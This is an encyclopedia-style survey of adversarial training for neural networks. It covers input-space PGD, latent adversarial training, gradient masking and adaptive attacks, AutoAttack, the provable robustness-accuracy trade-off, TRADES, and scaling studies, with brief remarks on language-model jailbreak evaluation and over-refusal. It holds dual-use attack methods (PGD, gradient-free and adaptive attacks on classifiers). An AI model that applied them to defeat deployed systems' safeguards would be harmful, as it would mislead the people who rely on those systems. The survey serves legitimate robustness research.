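# Adversarial training on internal representations and its effect on clean accuracy

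## Adversarial training on inputs and inside the network

Adversarial training is a way of making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm searches for a small change to each example that makes the network err, and the network learns from the changed example, either in place of the original or alongside it. In the standard form, the attack changes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Other methods work on the numbers that the network computes between input and output. A network trained on attacked images usually gets fewer ordinary images right, and much of the interest in internal methods comes from this drawback. People who propose these methods often claim a smaller drop in accuracy on ordinary images.

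### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered images so slightly that a person could hardly see the change, and networks that had classified the originals correctly got the altered copies wrong. The usual illustration is a picture of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a pattern too faint to notice changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Each pixel value changed by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

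Goodfellow and colleagues use a dot product to explain why such small changes to the input can fool a network. Suppose a unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ the sum changes as much as if about a thousand inputs had each shifted by 1. Random noise of the same size changes the sum much less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

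Let $x$ be an input that the classifier assigns to its correct class $y$. A changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong and $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. A bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to any single pixel value, while a bound on the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific wrong class chosen in advance.

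Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attack may change every input within the budget. Attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Inputs to language models seldom have one right label, so clean performance means benchmark scores and how often the model answers harmless requests. Vulnerability is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the unwanted output.

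### The min-max objective

The standard recipe comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. They replaced the loss at each example with the worst loss inside the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

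The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If training brought this worst-case loss near zero, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on the data in question, which is a much stronger property than surviving a particular attack. In practice, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network.

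Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ puts the result back inside the budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they used $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Suppose that a pixel has the value 120, so that the attack may move it between 112 and 128, and that it currently stands at 127. The algorithm computes how the loss would respond to a change in this pixel. If a higher value would raise the loss, the pixel goes up by 2, to 129. That is outside the budget, and the projection clips it to 128. All the other pixels move at the same time, each in its own direction. A single step of the full size $\epsilon$, starting from the original image, is the older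 fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

To train against this attack, the algorithm draws a batch of images and starts each at a random point within its perturbation budget. It takes seven PGD steps with the weights fixed, computes the loss on the resulting images, and updates the weights to lower that loss. It then discards the perturbations because they were computed for the old weights. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so one update takes about eight such passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

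The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses by showing that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the min-max objective. The theorem's assumptions do not hold in practice, because network units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

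"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against one gradient-sign step, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% against twenty. When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained on single-step attacks overfitted to those perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD.

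### Moving the perturbation inside

A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers at a layer between input and output are hidden activations, or latents. A cut at any layer divides the network into a feature extractor $f$, which turns the input into latents, and a remainder $g$, which turns the latents into an answer. The whole network computes $g(f(x))$. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use this notation to set the two kinds of training side by side. Input-space adversarial training solves

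$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

and latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The only difference is where $\delta_i$ is applied. PGD now perturbs the latents instead of the inputs, so it needs to backpropagate only through $g$. Each attack step therefore takes less computation, especially when the network is split at a later layer.

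Moving the perturbation from the input to a hidden layer changes which states the attack can reach. Any input perturbation $\delta$ shifts the activations at that layer by $f(x+\delta) - f(x)$, where $f$ is the part of the network up to that layer, but Casper and colleagues point out that some latent states correspond to no real input. They consider this an advantage because a latent attack can trigger a failure for which nobody has found an input. Their aim is robustness to unforeseen inputs, not defense against an intruder who edits activations. But a network may also use capacity to resist states that never occur. To limit this, they clip the attacked activations to the range that the current batch produces without an attack.

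The budget is also harder to interpret inside the network, because neurons don't share one scale as pixels do. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that corrects for each neuron's spread and found no clear difference in results. A more serious problem is that training can change the scale. If $f$ multiplies its output by 100 and $g$ first divides by 100, every clean answer stays the same, but a latent perturbation of fixed size has a hundredth of its former effect. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this kind of escape in 2014, when networks with unbounded activations made those activations very large. They found that perturbing the input usually worked better. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had reported the opposite for a small network on handwritten digits, where adversarial examples at the higher layers seemed the most useful.

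Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each, called its embedding. An attacker cannot change a word by 0.01, and gradients do not pass through the step that turns text into tokens. But an embedding is a list of numbers, so PGD can perturb it. Casper and colleagues treat embeddings as the first latent state, where $f$ is the lookup and $g$ is everything after it.

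Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, so a perturbation at one layer can affect every later layer. Within a layer, attention heads copy information between token positions, and neurons are single units that respond to patterns in the vector at their own position. A circuit is a small set of connected heads and neurons that researchers have shown to produce a particular behaviour.

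Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most activated random combinations of units looked as coherent as those that most activated single units. They concluded that the information is in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units. This is one reason some methods act on a direction in that space, meaning a weighted combination of many units.

### Four ways of targeting internals

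Researchers use similar language for methods that do quite different things to a network's internals. A method is adversarial training in the strict sense if it includes an inner attack, which is a search during training for the perturbation that most damages the current network.

Perturbing activations is LAT, and it contains an inner attack by definition.

Penalising changes in features adds a term to the loss that grows when the features move. A typical form is

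$$L\big(g(f(x')),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2,$$

where $x'$ is an attacked copy of $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If PGD finds a new $x'$ for each update, this is adversarial training with an additional internal target, and the perturbation still enters at the pixels. Some feature penalties use only clean images, for example to push the classes further apart in feature space. Those contain no attack and fall outside the strict sense.

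Methods that move chosen representations start with a fixed set of examples, such as harmful requests to a chatbot. Training pushes the activations on these examples away from their original values or towards a chosen target, and uses ordinary examples (retain data) to keep the rest of the model's behaviour the same. The basic version doesn't search for a worst case, but a developer can add such a search, and the combined method is then adversarial training.

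Changing selected components means scaling down an attention head, removing neurons, or updating only the weights of a circuit. None of this requires an attack unless the method trains the selected weights on attacked inputs or activations. In that case, the inner search for an attack remains, but the outer minimisation updates only the selected weights.

A method without an inner attack has no training budget $\epsilon$ to compare with that of PGD training, so the two methods have to be compared by how their models perform under the same attacks after training. The reliability of this comparison depends heavily on the quality of those attacks.

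### Gradient masking, adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

PGD follows gradients, so a network with useless gradients looks robust to it. This effect is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the attack cannot find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced the effect to operations without a usable derivative, randomness at test time, and very long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not depend on it.

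Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of gradient masking. It is likely if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if attacks that don't use gradients beat attacks that do, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. It is also likely if an unlimited perturbation budget fails to bring accuracy to zero, or if a larger budget does not help the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that other researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case.

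An adaptive attack targets a particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined. Almost all of these defences had already faced attacks that their inventors considered adaptive, but the original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

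One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, changes the hidden layers. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input changes which units are active, and the gradient carries no useful information. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested the defense with an improved PGD, which lowered its accuracy to 39.99%, and with an attack that uses no gradients, which lowered it to 20.44%. A gradient-free attack succeeding more often than a gradient-based one is on Athalye and colleagues' list of symptoms.

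Croce and Hein's retest used AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which does not change if the network multiplies all its class scores by a constant;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, with no use of gradients.

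The second loss addresses a failure of the usual cross-entropy loss, which becomes so flat when a network is extremely confident that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model in the retest, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the attack with the usual loss and 41.16% under the attack with the new loss.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. A network with latent adversarial training fell from 53.04% to 49.12%, and one whose training constrained its hidden features fell from 32.32% to 0.28%. AutoAttack has since become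 the standard robustness test for image classifiers. The public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to score more than 120 models by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the strongest possible attack. A large drop in accuracy under AutoAttack refutes a claim of robustness, but a defence that shows only a small drop might still fail against an attack designed for it. AutoAttack also assumes a fixed set of classes and a limit on the perturbation's norm. Prompts that get a chatbot to give a harmful answer have neither, so robustness figures for language models depend heavily on which attacks the evaluators chose.

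## Why robust training tends to lower clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about eight points of clean accuracy under adversarial training, and the loss grows with the perturbation budget. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 against several budgets. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% at $\epsilon = 2$ (on a 0–255 pixel scale), 86.5% at $\epsilon = 4$ and 79.6% at $\epsilon = 8$. At the largest budget, robust accuracy was 41.9%. Filling half of each training batch with unattacked images raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

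With only a small set of handwritten digits to train on, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, much as other ways of varying the training images do. The benefit shrank as the training set grew and then turned into a loss. Tsipras and colleagues therefore suspected that part of the loss was not caused by a shortage of data, and they constructed a task in which they could prove it.

### A task with a provable trade-off

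Each example in the task has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each equal to $\eta y$ plus random noise of variance 1. With $p = 0.95$, $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the first feature matches $y$ 95% of the time, while the sign of any single weak feature matches it only about 62% of the time.

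Together, however, the weak features can predict the label with a clean accuracy of about 99.9%. Their average has mean $0.3y$, and averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is therefore wrong only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6, shifting each weak feature by the full amount against the label moves the mean of the average from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack, because the attacker can reduce a 1 to 0.4 but can't change its sign.

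One might hope for a cleverer classifier that combines 99.9% clean accuracy with good robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none exists. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ on this task, then against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p = 0.95$, the bound on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier using only the first feature achieves.

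In about 50 of 1,000 clean examples, the first feature points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 errors, so it can follow the first feature in at most 10 of these 50 conflicts, or one in five. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label, so about 950 of 1,000 attacked examples are conflicts in which the first feature is right. The classifier cannot tell these from the conflicts in clean data, so it again follows the first feature at most one time in five and gets at most 190 right. In the remaining 50 examples, all the evidence points to the wrong label, and a classifier could get them right only by going against all its evidence, which would ruin its clean accuracy.

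More data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. Training does affect where on the trade-off a model ends up. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the mean of the weak features is raised to 0.4, ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and both clean and robust accuracy are 95%.

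"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports a similar pattern in real data, though only in a simple case, a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

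### What the bound means for internal methods

The theorem covers every function from inputs to labels, however it was found. A network with latent adversarial training, a feature penalty or an altered attention head still computes a function $g(f(x))$ of its input. Moving the training perturbation to a hidden layer can change which function training finds but cannot remove the limit. A reported result of 99% clean and 50% robust accuracy on the task above would mean that the attack was too weak.

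An internal method can still help if existing training falls short of what is possible. On the same task, a model with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy could improve a lot, since 95% on both is achievable. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. A new method can move a model closer to this frontier, which is a real gain, or along it, which only trades one kind of accuracy for the other. A single pair of accuracy figures is often not enough to tell which happened. The same difficulty arises with language models, where robustness may lead to over-refusal, meaning that a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

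One can calculate the frontier for the constructed task, but nobody knows where it lies for photographs or how closely photographs resemble that task.

### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that a developer can adjust. They start from a simple identity:

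$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is 100% minus robust accuracy, and the natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, where its label changes.

Lowering either a classifier's natural error (on unmodified inputs) or its robust error (under attack) can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that alternate in strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attack can move any point into a strip with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust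 error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second grows as the network's output on an attacked copy of an image moves further from its output on the clean image. It resembles the penalty on hidden features described earlier, but acts on the final output. $\lambda$ divides this penalty, so a larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness. PGD searches for the $x'$ that changes the output most. It has to start from a slightly shifted image, because at $x$ itself the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

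Zhang and colleagues varied the weight $1/\lambda$ for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. The network had 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at a weight of 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at 5. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 therefore lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 5.9. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the data.

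TRADES also gave early evidence that standard adversarial training did not achieve the best available trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a weight of 1, a wide network reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% against 20-step PGD, slightly better on both measures than the 87.3% and 47.0% of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. With a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% against PGD, a much larger gain, but its clean accuracy of 84.9% was more than two points below that of the Mądry network. AutoAttack later lowered the second TRADES model's robust accuracy to 53.1%, according to RobustBench.

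### The argument that the cost is avoidable

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the images themselves. They measured the distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The usual budget, which is the most an attacker may change any pixel value, is 0.031. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was about three times the budget after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

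Such gaps make a perfect classifier possible in principle. If any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class that has the nearest member. A perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classification stays correct. The task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap because its noise makes the two classes overlap. The attack is also large enough to move each weak feature the full distance between the class means.

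This proves less than it may seem to. The classifier in the proof needs to know every possible image of every class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that classes far apart in a data set may not be far apart across all images. Large distances are also likely under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because the distance between two CIFAR-10 images is the largest difference in any of their 3,072 numbers. Even two photographs of the same class will usually be far apart, so a gap between classes is weak evidence about how hard it is to learn a robust boundary from 50,000 examples. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that a perfect classifier might exist. They argued that today's networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose it if robust training removed those features.

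The two positions therefore differ less on what is possible than on what causes the observed loss. Yang and colleagues have useful experimental evidence on the cause. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the corresponding test images. The network had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on its training images, but it generalised poorly. Its clean accuracy was about 16 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a gap of only 6 points under ordinary training.

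Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training and often improves generalisation. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy, so more than half of the gap in clean accuracy remained. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised both clean and robust accuracy for TRADES, but for standard adversarial training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robustness. The robust accuracies were measured against 10-step PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Still, the results suggest that part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from poor generalisation, which a method that works on hidden layers could improve.

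### More data and larger models

If poor generalisation is the problem, more training images should help. The TRADES penalty makes it easy to use unlabelled ones, because it compares two outputs and needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) builds on this with *robust self-training*. A developer trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses its predictions to label extra images, and then trains a robust network on all of them. The ordinary classifier's labels also help the robust network reach high clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 without extra images, it reached 83.9% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about the same as that of standard adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was slightly lower.

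The late-2020 RobustBench standings allow a fairly direct comparison between two October 2020 networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16. The network trained with extra data had 91.1% clean and 65.9% robust accuracy, which was 5.8 and 8.7 points higher than the 85.3% and 57.1% of the network trained without it. For the milder $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the best network with extra data had 94.7% clean accuracy, almost the same as the ordinarily trained network on the list, although that one was smaller.

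Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far this can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images from image generators of different quality. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss, in simplified form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

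where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, and $E$ is what remains. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With the help of this formula they chose an efficient balance of network size and data, trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record.

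The formula predicts, however, that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Matching people would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the record network needed. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, but it suggests that scale alone is unlikely to close the gap.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found a reason for the predicted ceiling. In a small study, they showed people images that AutoAttack had produced against the record network. Judging from their answers, about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted the original label, including a horse that no longer looked like one. This complicates the argument from separated classes, because ordinary photographs of two classes may be far apart while the space between them contains images that people would assign to the other class, some within the attacker's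 budget. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy would have to give those images their original labels.

### Current standings

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model on each list, the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier, and the average gap between robust models and ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture.

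| Data set and budget | Leader: clean | Leader: robust | Best ordinary: clean | Average gap, matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

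The matched comparison is more relevant to how much robust training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers also have better architectures. But about half of the matches use a related architecture because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one. For ImageNet, he used ordinary models trained with an older recipe, so robust training may lower accuracy there by more than the comparison shows.

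The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, which spreads the same number of photographs over ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. A shortage of data could explain this, but the finer classes may also lie closer together, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from these figures.

The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The best ordinary classifier improved from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same years, so the gap fell from about 25 points to 14. Extra data can hardly explain this, because Bunzel counts only one of the 30 robust ImageNet models as using any. Better architectures and training recipes are the likelier cause. On the CIFAR-10 list with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the robust model with the highest clean accuracy combines a robust network with an ordinary one and is 4.3 points below the best ordinary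 classifier.

All four leaders in the table use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method by Amini and colleagues that changes hidden features. They insert an operator before each activation function in a network that has already gone through adversarial training. The operator replaces any feature close to its average over the training set with that average, so small variations no longer reach the next layer. Amini and colleagues present this as a way to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. The method involves no inner attack, so it supplements adversarial training on inputs rather than replacing it. Testing it requires caution because the operator is flat near the average and could cause gradient masking.

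## Perturbing hidden layers in image classifiers

*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the earliest methods for perturbing the hidden layers of deep networks, aimed mainly at clean accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues had trained on hidden perturbations in 2013, but their way of computing them was too slow for large networks. The 2017 method needs almost no extra computation to produce the perturbations. It uses them as a regulariser, a change to training that helps a network generalise to new images.

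### Borrowed gradients as a regulariser

Ordinary training already computes the gradient of the loss at every hidden layer during backpropagation. The algorithm of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues stores the sign of this gradient at each block of the network, then adds a small multiple of the stored signs to the activations of the next batch of images. At test time, the network runs without these additions.

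Each image therefore receives a perturbation computed for a different image, usually one of another class. This search is much weaker than PGD and is adversarial training only in a loose sense. Still, applying gradients from other images at all layers of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network lowered its accuracy from 92.4% to 14.2% at the largest perturbation size tested, while a gradient-sign step on the input lowered it to 33.9%. Applying gradients from other images only to the input had almost no effect.

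Training with these perturbations improved clean accuracy throughout. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that a 56-layer residual network went from 91.5% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the older AlexNet went from 56.1% to 59.2%. A stronger wide network went only from 96.0% to 96.4% on CIFAR-10 but gained about two points on CIFAR-100. Most of the benefit came from perturbing the deeper layers. On a CIFAR-10 network with 89.4% accuracy, perturbing only the earliest layers added 0.1 points, and extending the perturbations through the deeper layers added 1.9.

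The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on clean accuracy. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had 89.4% clean accuracy and 34.7% under a gradient-sign attack with a budget of 0.1. Training on attacked inputs gave 88.7% and 77.1%, and training with borrowed hidden gradients gave 91.2% and 68.4%. The hidden perturbations therefore gave the highest clean accuracy of the three but less robustness than input-space training. However, this attack takes a single step, and Mądry and colleagues had found that networks can resist single-step attacks and still fail completely against PGD.

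To investigate why the two kinds of training differ, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also measured how strongly a small network's hidden features respond to input changes in different directions. Training on attacked inputs weakened the response in all directions, including the strongest ones. Training with hidden perturbations mostly weakened it in directions where it was already weak, so the network kept more of the variation it needs to tell classes apart.

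### Fragile hidden layers in robust networks

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, tested whether networks already adversarially trained with PGD on inputs were also robust to perturbations of their hidden layers. Their notation differs from that of Casper and colleagues: $f$ is the whole network, $h_i$ is the part up to layer $i$, and $g_i$ is the part after it, so $f(x) = g_i(h_i(x))$. They ran PGD on the activations $h_i(x)$ and measured how often $g_i$ still gave the right class.

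Such a test needs a budget for each layer. Kumari and colleagues take it from the effect of real input attacks:

$$\epsilon_i \;\propto\; \operatorname{mean}_{x}\; \big\| h_i(x) - h_i(x^{\text{adv}}) \big\|_\infty .$$

The latent attack's budget at layer $i$ is proportional to the average, over all test images $x$, of the largest change in any single activation at that layer between $x$ and its attacked copy $x^{\text{adv}}$. For example, if the largest changes for three images are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.4. With a proportionality constant of 1, the latent attack may then change every activation at that layer by up to 0.4.

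With these budgets, the upper parts of the robust networks were less robust than the networks as a whole. Accuracy under attack fell as the cut moved deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers. The pattern was similar on all the data sets tested.

Kumari and colleagues explain why this might matter with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can stretch distances. The constant $L_f$ is a number such that $\|f(x+\nu) - f(x)\| \le L_f \|\nu\|$ for every change $\nu$. With $L_h$ and $L_g$ as the constants of the lower and upper parts,

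$$\|g(h(x+\nu)) - g(h(x))\| \;\le\; L_g\,\|h(x+\nu) - h(x)\| \;\le\; L_g L_h\,\|\nu\| ,$$

and therefore $L_f \le L_g L_h$. If training makes the upper part less sensitive and leaves the lower part as it was, the limit on the whole network's sensitivity falls.

A small product guarantees a small $L_f$, but, as Kumari and colleagues acknowledge, a network can have a small $L_f$ even if both of its parts are very sensitive. The lower part may also become more sensitive during training and cancel the improvement. When they estimated the constants by adding random noise, the robust networks had lower values of $L_f$ than ordinary networks, but the constants for the upper parts showed no such pattern. Random noise seldom points in the most harmful direction, so these estimates are probably too low.

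### When latent robustness implies input robustness

A network small enough to check by hand shows how a robust classifier can look fragile inside. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three hidden features:

$$h = (x_1,\; 2x_1,\; x_2), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_1 - h_2 + h_3 .$$

The first two terms cancel, so the output is $x_2$. The network's prediction is positive if the output is above zero. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.1.

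The same input attack can move the three features by at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. A latent attack that can move each feature independently by these amounts can raise $h_1$ by 0.1, lower $h_2$ by 0.2 and raise $h_3$ by 0.1, which changes the output by $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5$. For the input $(1,\,0.3)$, the features are $(1,\,2,\,0.3)$ and the output is 0.3. The latent attack can change the features to $(0.9,\,2.2,\,0.2)$, which gives an output of $-0.2$ and a wrong answer. No input can produce these features, because the second feature is always twice the first.

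The Lipschitz bound is even looser here. If we measure every change by its largest entry, the lower part can double a change and the upper part can multiply it by 4, so the bound is 8, while the network's true constant is 1. A single budget for all features, as in the rule of Kumari and colleagues, would also make the box larger. With a budget of 0.2, the largest possible change in any feature, the latent attack could move the output by 0.8.

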